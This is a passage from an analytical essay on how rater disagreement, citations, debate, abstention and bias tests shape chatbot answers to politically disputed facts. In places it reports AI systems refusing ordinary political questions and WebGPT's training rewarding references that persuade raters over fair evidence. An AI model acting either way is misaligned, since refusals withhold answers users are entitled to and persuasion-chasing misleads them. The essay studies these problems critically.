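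The effect could be large. In the 30/70 pool, the direct answer gets 41% of the votes when raters choose the answer they prefer. If 90% of group A and 80% of group B accepted that the quotation supports the claim (these figures are invented), 83% of the pool would mark the claim as supported.

There is some evidence that raters agree more when the questions are narrower. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), raters judged the same conversations in two ways. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.37 when they decided whether the model had said anything harmful, and 0.53 when they decided whether it had broken any of several specific rules, such as a ban on threats. But the raters were judging harmful language, not disputed facts.

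### How three early systems scored support

For *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, open links and save quotations, then write an answer from them. It could also stop without answering if a question was nonsensical or controversial. Contractors provided about 6,000 demonstrations of how to use the browser and compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, nearly all to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

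For each comparison, raters judged how trustworthy each answer's sources were, marked how well each claim was supported, and then gave an overall rating. OpenAI told them to consider unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question. It did not ask them to do their own research. A comparison took about ten minutes, and OpenAI paid by the hour, so raters lost no money by checking carefully.

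OpenAI trained WebGPT's reward model only on the overall rating, so the claim-by-claim marks affected training only if they changed a rater's overall verdict. Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, the same rate as InstructGPT's raters. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because WebGPT's raters could also call two answers equally good, but they provide no evidence that checking sources made overall preferences more consistent.

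People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out false answers, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to give an answer with one word-for-word quotation from a page found through Google. The program limited quotations to text that appeared on the page, so the model could not invent one. Raters saw two answers with their quotations and marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. They then chose the answer they preferred.

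The reward model learned to predict raters' preferences and their marks for plausibility and support, so support influenced it more directly than in WebGPT. Raters judged answers from the best versions both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. Each test used fewer than 125 questions.

Glaese and colleagues, also at DeepMind, extended the method to conversations with a chatbot called Sparrow. Raters first said whether the model should search the web, then compared four replies, two with evidence from the web and two without. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time.

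The three teams defined support differently, and each definition lets a rater's own beliefs back in.

| System | What counted as support | Where the rater's beliefs can enter |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | A reliable source backs the claim, or the claim is common knowledge. | In deciding which sources are reliable and what is common knowledge |
| GopherCite | The quotation convinces the rater that the whole answer is true. An answer the rater knows to be false is unsupported. | In "knowing" that an answer is false |
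| Sparrow | The evidence convinces the rater that the answer is correct. | In how much evidence it takes to convince the rater |

A rater who was certain that recent warming is natural would be following GopherCite's instructions if they marked the academy's quotation as unsupported. A stricter instruction would ask raters to assume the passage is accurate and then judge whether the sentence follows from it. That should reduce political disagreement further, but raters who know a passage is wrong would need a separate way to report it.

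### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues found that an answer can be supported by its source and still be false. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA questions plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative when they compared the answers with the test's lists of correct and incorrect ones. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink's advertising slogan. It also said that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, and cited a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

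The requirement to quote was part of the problem. If no page states that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, the model has nothing to quote in support of a truthful answer. Truthful answers about global warming are easier to support, because scientists have published many rebuttals of the common denials. A new political rumour is more like the Red Bull case, since the only pages that mention it in its first hours may be the ones spreading it.

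TruthfulQA's questions are designed to provoke errors, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. Some of Sparrow's developers checked its factual claims in 100 conversations and rated around 80% as true or mostly true. Glaese and colleagues still caution that a supported statement isn't necessarily correct.

GopherCite scored barely higher on TruthfulQA than the model it was built from, which scored 21.2% without citations. WebGPT did clearly better than GPT-3. Nakano and colleagues think WebGPT improved because their instructions favoured reliable sources and Bing had already filtered its results. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. The systems differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that requiring citations does little to make answers more truthful unless someone also judges the sources.

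Citations can also make errors harder to notice. Nakano and colleagues worried that WebGPT's references made its answers look more authoritative and would lead people to rely on them too much. Forum AI, the company with the expert-trained graders, asked four current chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. It found that answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

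Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, and Forum AI sells such evaluations. But if the finding about citations is right, raters who treat a good-looking list of references as a sign of accuracy will often reward the wrong answer.

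### Two well-sourced answers, two conclusions

An answer can mislead by what it leaves out, even when every citation is accurate and every source is reliable. For example, the direct and debated answers about warming could each cite three facts, and either could still mislead by omitting others.

| | Direct answer | Debated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cited facts | The carbon added to the air has the chemical signature of fossil fuels. | The climate changed many times before people burned fossil fuels. |
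| | Carbon dioxide traps heat. | The sun's output rises and falls. |
| | The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed. | Early estimates showed surface warming slow down after 1998. |
| Conclusion | Human activity is the main cause of recent warming. | Natural causes may explain much of recent warming. |

All six facts are true, so a rater who checks them against their sources will give both answers full marks. The debated answer is misleading because it omits that the sun's output has not risen since the mid-twentieth century and that its starting year, 1998, was unusually hot. Since the citation scores are tied, raters choose the answer they prefer, and the 30/70 pool again gives the debated answer 59% of the vote.

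Requiring a source for the conclusion as well doesn't solve the problem, because the model can quote a newspaper column that draws the same conclusion. Raters could also check whether an answer omits important evidence, but they would need to know the evidence already, and citations were supposed to let them judge answers without that expertise.

Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure for training WebGPT rewards the model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept the assumptions behind a question. GopherCite's raters would have found such selection especially hard to notice, because they saw a quotation and the page's title but not the rest of the page.

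Complaints about political bias are often about omissions too. Fox News reported that three major chatbots, when asked for the latest developments about a Democratic candidate, largely left out the controversy over his deleted Reddit posts. Raters could verify every citation in those answers without finding the omission.

### Which sources count

Requiring citations shifts much of the political dispute from the claim to the source. In the July 2020 survey about COVID-19, Republicans and Democrats chose different outlets even when they could earn money for correct answers. Nakano and colleagues said that deciding how to rate sources' trustworthiness required difficult judgement calls, and that they did not expect everyone to agree with those calls.

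The simplest way to settle which sources raters may use is to give them a list. In July 2025, Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet that listed which websites contractors for the data-labelling company Surge AI could and could not use while helping to fine-tune Anthropic's Claude. *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025) reproduces parts of the article. The list permitted more than 120 sites, including Bloomberg, the New England Journal of Medicine and ten US universities. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* adds that it barred more than 50, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

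These choices don't look partisan, since the barred newspapers include one with a liberal editorial page and another with a conservative one. They don't look like a ranking by reliability either, because contractors could use Harvard but not Stanford. Nobody has confirmed the reason, but Tom's Guide thinks it was most likely copyright or licensing. A list drawn up for legal reasons can still change the evidence behind an answer. Barring Wiley, for example, removes a publisher of many scientific journals.

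Anthropic said it had not known about the spreadsheet. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* quotes a spokesperson saying that a vendor created it "without our involvement". If so, a developer can be unaware of the source rules behind its own training data. According to Tom's Guide, contractors used the permitted sites to write prompts and answers, so the list may not have directly affected how they scored citations.

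Menick and colleagues doubted that a list of trusted sites could be enough, because even good sources such as Wikipedia contain errors and no list covers every claim. But a developer that relies on a search engine instead gives influence to anyone who can publish pages it finds.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined this risk before the November 2026 US midterm elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard's analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the text mentioned no source except a partisan site.

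ChatGPT cited the sites in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, but the ranking is rough because each chatbot gave only about 24 answers. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more often in that period, so the difference may reflect how much material was available rather than the chatbots' politics.

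The audit doesn't show how often chatbots cite such sites when answering election questions in general, because NewsGuard built the prompts around sites it had already chosen. Nor does it show that the answers were false, since a partisan site can report a fact correctly. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and Pew Research Center reports that NewsGuard is launching a news chatbot that uses only sources the company has rated as reliable.

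Other tests found that publishers with an agenda can get their material into chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a site one man built with AI to influence what chatbots tell voters. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but it often linked to the Ballot Brief when the newspaper repeated the test.

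Developers seem able to limit the problem. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT's answers picked up fake local-news sites about key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Chatbots may also be no worse than search engines. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search engines and cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often.

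Raters need to judge the source separately from whether the quoted passage supports the model's sentence. If they check only for support, a model can earn a high reward by quoting a site that someone set up last month for models to quote. Showing the site's owner beside each passage would help, but raters may miss even that. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites made to look like them. As with expert panels, a developer can at least set and publish its criteria for judging sources in advance.

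### Letting raters hear both sides

The WebGPT and GopherCite papers both propose debate as a remedy for selective evidence. One model argues for a claim and a second looks for evidence against it. In the warming example, the second model could point out that 1998 was unusually hot, so the rater wouldn't have to know this in advance.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested the idea with people who held strong views about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 judges with mainstream beliefs and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. A judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating, then spent three rounds either questioning two AI debaters or hearing from a single AI adviser. The adviser argued for the correct side about half the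 time. All the AIs were GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over the single adviser was larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, but about half of that came from the adviser lowering those judges' accuracy. The 4.7-point advantage for sceptical judges could be due to chance.

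Selected evidence can persuade people to abandon a correct answer. Among judges who began with the right answer and then heard a single adviser argue for the wrong one, only 49.3% were still right at the end. A rater who reads a one-sided answer with good citations is in much the same position.

The experiment is less informative about settled but politically contested claims than its title suggests. The two groups began with almost the same accuracy, so their general views on COVID-19 hardly affected how well they judged these claims. One claim concerned whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones, a detail that a person of either outlook might get wrong. By contrast, in the two-group example about warming, accuracy is 90% in one group and 20% in the other. Debate may help people with details they are unsure of without changing their minds about the claim that defines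 their side.

Results for confident judges give some reason for that doubt. When judges were wrong but at least 70% sure, debate corrected them 33.3% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the single adviser, although this difference could also be due to chance. Judges remained overconfident after debate. Their Brier score was 0.231. This score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A judge with the same 70% accuracy who always claimed to be 70% sure would have scored 0.21.

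Rahman and colleagues compared debate with advice from a single adviser, but not with reading the sources alone. The improvement might therefore come from seeing evidence for both sides rather than from the debate itself. If so, a developer could get most of the benefit by showing raters the best passages for and against a claim. This need not lead to false balance in the chatbot, because raters still judge the claim true or false and the developer trains on that judgment.

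AI judges might replace human raters. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges given personas with human-like backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas. It isn't obvious why an invented background should help.

Debate with human judges isn't a cheap substitute for experts. Each session took about 11 minutes, or about $3.70 at $20 an hour. Using one judge for each of the 1,500 contested comparisons in the earlier example would cost about $5,500, and on these figures the judges would be wrong about 30% of the time. Using five judges for each would cost about $27,500, more than twice the $11,250 needed to verify a claim in each comparison from scratch.

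## Abstaining, hedging and presenting both sides

A developer who can't afford experts or debates may try to keep the model out of the dispute. People use "neutrality" for at least four ways of doing this. The developer can drop disputed items from the training data, or train the model to refuse the question, hedge the claim, or report both positions.

### Four practices called neutrality

The table shows how each practice might work out for the warming question.

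| Practice | What a user might read | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the item | Whatever the model would have written anyway | Nothing from raters about this question |
| Refusing | "I can't help with political topics." | To decline when a question sounds political |
| Hedging | "Human activity may play some part in recent warming." | To sound less sure than the evidence warrants |
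| Reporting both positions | "Some people blame human activity, and others point to natural cycles." | To present a public dispute as if the evidence were divided |

When a developer drops a pair of answers about warming, the reward model isn't trained on votes for that pair, so the model's answer depends on pre-training and on what it learned from other subjects. This can be better than training on the votes. In the earlier example, training on the 30/70 pool's votes cut a model's odds of giving the accurate answer from 1,000 to 1 to about 26 to 1. Without those votes, the odds would have stayed near 1,000 to 1. But dropping the pair also preserves any mistake the model picked up in pre-training.

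When raters judged two answers equally good, *WebGPT* counted the result as a 50% vote for each, which pushes the reward model towards giving both the same score. If ratings on other subjects had led the model to score the direct answer higher, ties would narrow the gap, while dropping the pair would leave it unchanged.

WebGPT is also an early example of dropping questions. While browsing, the model could issue a command that ended the search and skipped the answer, with "Nonsense" or "Controversial" as the reason, which left raters no answer to compare. Raters could also flag a question that made no sense or "should not be answered" and skip the comparison. OpenAI removed these flags late in the project because it felt that raters were overusing them.

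Letting raters skip items can also distort a vote. If half of group B in the 30/70 pool skipped the warming question, the direct answer's share of the remaining votes would rise from 41% to 52%. If half of group A skipped it instead, the share would fall to 32%. A developer who wants to drop a disputed item should therefore remove it for everyone rather than let individual raters skip it.

A model has to learn refusal from examples, instructions or ratings. Raters tend to mark refusals down, as the survey of 1,396 people found, so a developer who wants a model to refuse usually has to ask for refusals. The model may then treat words such as "climate" or "election" as cues to refuse, and decline a pupil's question about how greenhouse gases trap heat. Refusing can also make a model look honest without making it useful. With one prompt, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions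 in TruthfulQA, a test that rates that reply as truthful but uninformative.

Hedging is helpful when it reflects the evidence. But if raters favour "may" and "might" mainly on politically disputed claims, the model learns to express doubt when a topic is political. On most other subjects, raters prefer confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit annotators' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. Training could therefore produce a model that hedges on well-known facts because they are politically disputed, even when it knows them, but answers confidently about obscure facts it doesn't know.

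Reporting both positions is appropriate for a question such as whether to tax carbon, where people weigh costs and risks differently. Reporting both positions on the cause of global warming creates false balance unless the answer also makes clear which one the evidence supports.

### The arithmetic of abstaining

Abstention makes the most sense when a model doesn't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

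They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering gives it this result on average:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the highest score should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula yields 3.)

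| Chance of being right | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

The threshold can reflect how much harm a mistake would do. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from a collection of documents, uses a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, so a system should answer only if it is at least 80% confident. For a voter registration deadline, a developer might set the threshold t at 0.95, which makes the penalty 19.

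Models can, to some extent, follow instructions to abstain when their confidence is below a given threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, usually abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When the researchers gave it an explicit threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have.

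Some leading models still often guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of such cases and GPT-6.2 Sol in 55%. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put the rate at 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. Google's models guess much less. Huxiu's Chinese news article *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon.

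These rates don't measure how often a model is wrong overall. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers on the same test than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so it had fewer occasions to guess. The questions also cover a broad range of topics, so the results don't show how models treat politically disputed facts. The results suggest developers have much more to gain from teaching models to abstain on obscure facts than on famous ones.

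### When disagreement looks like uncertainty

The formula works only if p is the probability that an answer is true. Kalai and colleagues define the model's confidence by what the grader will accept, which is equivalent to that probability when the grader has the correct answer but not when the graders are raters who disagree about politics.

Suppose 62% of raters from the 60/40 pool accept the direct answer about warming, and each acceptance earns 1 point while each rejection loses 3. Giving the answer then earns 0.62 − 0.38 × 3 = −0.52 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. A rule designed to discourage guessing would therefore train the model to abstain on a question it can answer correctly. If the answer were instead graded against a gold label based on the evidence, and had a 99% chance of being right, it would earn 0.96 points on average.

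Abstention limits the damage from a bad rater pool. In the 30/70 pool, 59% of raters prefer the debated answer. If the same share accepted it as right, giving it would earn −0.64 points on average, and the model would learn to abstain instead. Abstaining is better than false balance here, but with a gold label the model would have learned to give the user the correct answer.

Treating the share of raters who believe a claim as the probability that it is true can also lead a developer to train a model to assert something uncertain. Suppose 80% of raters are convinced that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident, while the evidence leaves the odds about even. Because 80% exceeds the 75% threshold, the developer would train the model to assert the laboratory origin. Judged by the evidence, that answer has an expected score of −1.

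Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models lack knowledge also fits settled claims poorly. Their standard example is a birthday, an arbitrary fact that a model can't work out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the pre-training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. The cause of global warming, however, appears in textbooks, encyclopedias and thousands of news stories, so a model that hedges about it has probably learned that people argue about the subject.

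When raters disagree about a fact, a developer should check whether the evidence is divided too, and train the model to express uncertainty only if it is.

### What two-sided answers do to readers

Journalists faced the problem of false balance long before chatbots did, and psychologists have tested its effects. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016), 393 people each saw how a panel of economists had judged one of four statements. One statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 93% of the economists agreed with it, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed.

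Some participants saw only these percentages. Others also read a short comment from one economist on each side, with the percentages still in view. The comments made people perceive less agreement on the two statements that most of the economists supported, but had little effect on the two that divided the panel. For the two widely supported statements, people who read the comments were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

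Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments with film reviews, where opposing excerpts made it harder for participants to tell widely praised films from those that divided critics. The effects were modest, at 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations. The largest was in the experiment where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it.

None of these topics was as politically charged as global warming, and Koehler notes that people with strong opinions may respond differently. Earlier results were mixed. Balanced articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism made readers perceive more disagreement among experts, but in another study he reviews, a dissenting expert's comments had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed.

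According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* (2022), two-sided coverage can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change. Participants in the research gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the broad agreement among experts.

That remedy resembles "weight of evidence" reporting, which *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* describes as presenting conflicting views and indicating where most expert opinion lies. The BBC and other organisations have adopted it. Koehler's result suggests that it only partly solves the problem. A chatbot that mentions a 97% consensus and then gives each side an equally long paragraph may still leave readers thinking that scientists are divided. The size of the effect with chatbots is unknown, because none of these experiments tested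 them.

### Chatbots that refuse political questions

Google restricted what its Gemini chatbot would say about elections ahead of the 2024 votes. In June 2024, WIRED reported that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both refused to say who had won the 2020 US presidential election. Refusing to say that Joe Biden won doesn't affect both sides equally, because his victory is a settled fact that mainly one side disputes. Google's restriction looked even-handed because it applied to elections in general.

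Some refusals have been politically uneven. In early 2023, ChatGPT users circulated examples in which it declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump but wrote one praising Joe Biden. In September 2024, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa gave users reasons to vote for Kamala Harris but declined to give reasons to vote for Trump. Amazon called this an error and fixed it. These examples don't show how often uneven refusals happen, because users are more likely to share a striking refusal than an ordinary answer.

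Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh made a more systematic comparison in 2023, asking three chatbots about Russian, Ukrainian and American politics in three languages. Whatever the reason, Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, consistently refused to answer questions asked in Russian about Vladimir Putin, even when Google's own search engine had the information.

OpenAI now counts unjustified refusals as political bias in its tests. By the November 2026 US midterms, the main complaint about chatbots was that they gave voters wrong answers. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions* (2026), an AI-generated comparison of news coverage, found reported error rates from 5.1% to almost 40%. The studies asked different questions in different months, so the range is weak evidence of which chatbots are reliable. The study with the lowest overall error rate found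 a rate of 13.9% for questions about voting logistics.

Partial abstention suits questions about voting logistics. Deadlines and polling places change, a wrong answer can keep someone from voting, and the local election office has the correct information. When its answer is uncertain, a chatbot can send the user there. There is no comparable reason to withhold the result of a past election.

### Arguments for and against staying silent

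The best argument for abstaining is that nobody elected the companies that build chatbots, and many people would rather leave influence over political disputes to voters, courts and universities. A company that abstains at least avoids favouring its own side. Developers also have reason to be humble about what they know. If they had trained models in 2020 to dismiss a laboratory origin for COVID-19, they would have spread a premature verdict.

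Scale makes both concerns more serious. A popular chatbot can repeat one slant in millions of private conversations, where no opponent sees it or replies, whereas other columnists can answer a newspaper columnist's mistakes in print. People who worry about this may prefer a chatbot that says too little over one that is very persuasive.

These arguments are persuasive about candidates, policies and moral questions, but much weaker for settled facts, because silence also has political effects. If a chatbot answers questions about chemistry but declines to name the cause of global warming, the user may reasonably infer that the cause is in doubt. OpenAI's Model Spec raises a related concern, that avoiding topics at scale could shut some viewpoints out of public life.

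Abstaining also rewards people for disputing facts. If developers abstain whenever 30% of the public rejects a claim, a party can remove an inconvenient fact from chatbots by persuading its supporters to reject it. The opposing party then has a reason to do the same. Users who get a refusal will look elsewhere, perhaps on search engines, which did worse than chatbots in NPR's test on foreign propaganda.

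A developer can show humility and still have the model answer. The answer can include its date, the strength of the evidence, and what would change the conclusion. It would describe the uncertainty about the origin of COVID-19 but state the cause of global warming plainly. The concern about legitimacy remains because someone must still decide which claims are settled, but having the model refuse also requires someone to decide which questions are too political.

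### One answer that separates fact from policy

A model can state a settled fact, acknowledge that people dispute it, and leave the policy question open. For the warming question, it might write:

> Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, mostly through greenhouse gases from burning fossil fuels. Several independent lines of evidence support this, and major scientific bodies accept it. The usual alternative explanations, such as a brighter sun, don't match the measurements, though many people still doubt that humans are the main cause. People who accept the science still disagree about how fast to cut emissions and who should pay.

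The answer opens with the fact, so a user who reads only the first sentence still learns it. It describes the disagreement as one among the public and doesn't pair a scientist with a dissenter, the format that misled Koehler's participants. The last two sentences take no position on carbon taxes, and a shorter answer could omit them if the user asked only about the cause.

The same structure works for facts unwelcome to the left. An answer about the 1980s could say that US unemployment fell under President Reagan, that many Democrats at the time did not think it had, and that how much credit he deserves is a separate question.

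Raters' ordinary votes may not teach a model to write this way. A rubric could, if it required answers to state the correct cause, checked that they don't present public doubt as scientific doubt, and rewarded balance only in the part about policy.

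## Testing for accuracy and for political neutrality

A developer could turn such a rubric into a test and run it on every new model. The choice of test matters because developers train towards whatever they measure. OpenAI built its test of political bias to guide training as well as to track progress, and Anthropic runs one before each launch. If a company tracks a neutrality score but seldom checks whether its models get settled facts right, its staff will write rater guidelines and grader instructions that raise the score, and they may not notice if accuracy falls.

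### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, from immigration to parenting. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative question opens with "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one is about why the country funds "racist border militarization". An AI grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores the answers for five kinds of bias.

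| Axis | What the grader penalises |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Echoing and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one perspective where several legitimate ones exist |
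| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier models, the worst of which were GPT-4o at 0.107 and o3 at 0.138. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

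OpenAI also applied the test to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any political bias. That figure covers all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts the share of US Claude conversations that touch on politics, policy or social issues at about 5.75%. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's estimate would mean bias in fewer than about one in 600 political answers, which is still low. OpenAI was still using the test in 2026, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

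None of the five axes measures whether an answer is true. The debated answer about warming could get a perfect score, since it is polite, offers no opinion, covers both sides and doesn't refuse to answer. In Curmudgucation's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?*, Peter Greene, a former English teacher, rejects the idea that presenting both sides makes an answer unbiased, and says he doesn't need both sides of flat-earth theory or Holocaust denial. He also points out that adding bias to a question changes the question, so the five versions needn't get the same answer.

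OpenAI's definitions offer the best reply to this criticism. Coverage counts as asymmetric only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and invalidation means dismissing a user "beyond factual disagreement". Under these definitions, the direct answer about warming doesn't need a paragraph on the sceptics' view, and the model may tell a user that a claim is false. But the definitions don't penalise an inaccurate answer. The grader also has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and the simplified instructions OpenAI published don't explain how. OpenAI can test accuracy separately, so the bias test doesn't have to measure it. The danger is that a developer trains on the bias score without giving accuracy at least as much weight.

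### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of even-handedness that compares a model's answers to matching requests from opposite political sides. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers in a pair and judges whether they are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defends one party's policy in three detailed paragraphs and the other's in a few bullet points gets a low score. The grader separately records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

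In November 2025, even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic considered the top four about equal. It cautioned that the models ran with different settings, and that other measures of political bias might give quite different results.

Using a Claude model to grade Claude invites suspicion, so Anthropic had other models grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual even-handedness judgements, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The remaining disagreements are relevant to settled claims because the two models differed over whether unequal evidence is a fault. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which both answers were helpful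 but one had noticeably better arguments and evidence, while Claude failed such pairs.

Scores have since risen. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. By October, Anthropic was reporting 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, an AI-run site, did not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result on the Anthropic pages it retrieved. It ran 36 pairs of its own, and two graders from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This is consistent with 99%, but with so few pairs, the true rate on such prompts could be as low as 82%.

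Anthropic also trains for even-handedness directly, by rewarding answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait it has used is answering in a way that wouldn't let anyone identify the model as conservative or liberal. The direct answer about warming could fail that standard because many Americans associate the science with the left. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate too, so whether training favours the direct answer depends on how much weight the grader gives each aim.

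### A pair with lopsided facts

Suppose a test asks a model to evaluate the evidence that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and then the evidence that natural causes are. This pair is invented, but Anthropic's test includes requests to evaluate evidence. An honest model would answer both requests with equal care and courtesy, and conclude that the evidence supports the first claim but not the second. The table compares this model with two others that treat the requests more alike.

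| Model | Evidence for human causes | Evidence for natural causes | Similar strength of evidence? | Same standard of proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Describes it as strong | Describes it as weak | No | Yes |
| Flattering | Describes it as strong | Describes it as strong | Yes | No |
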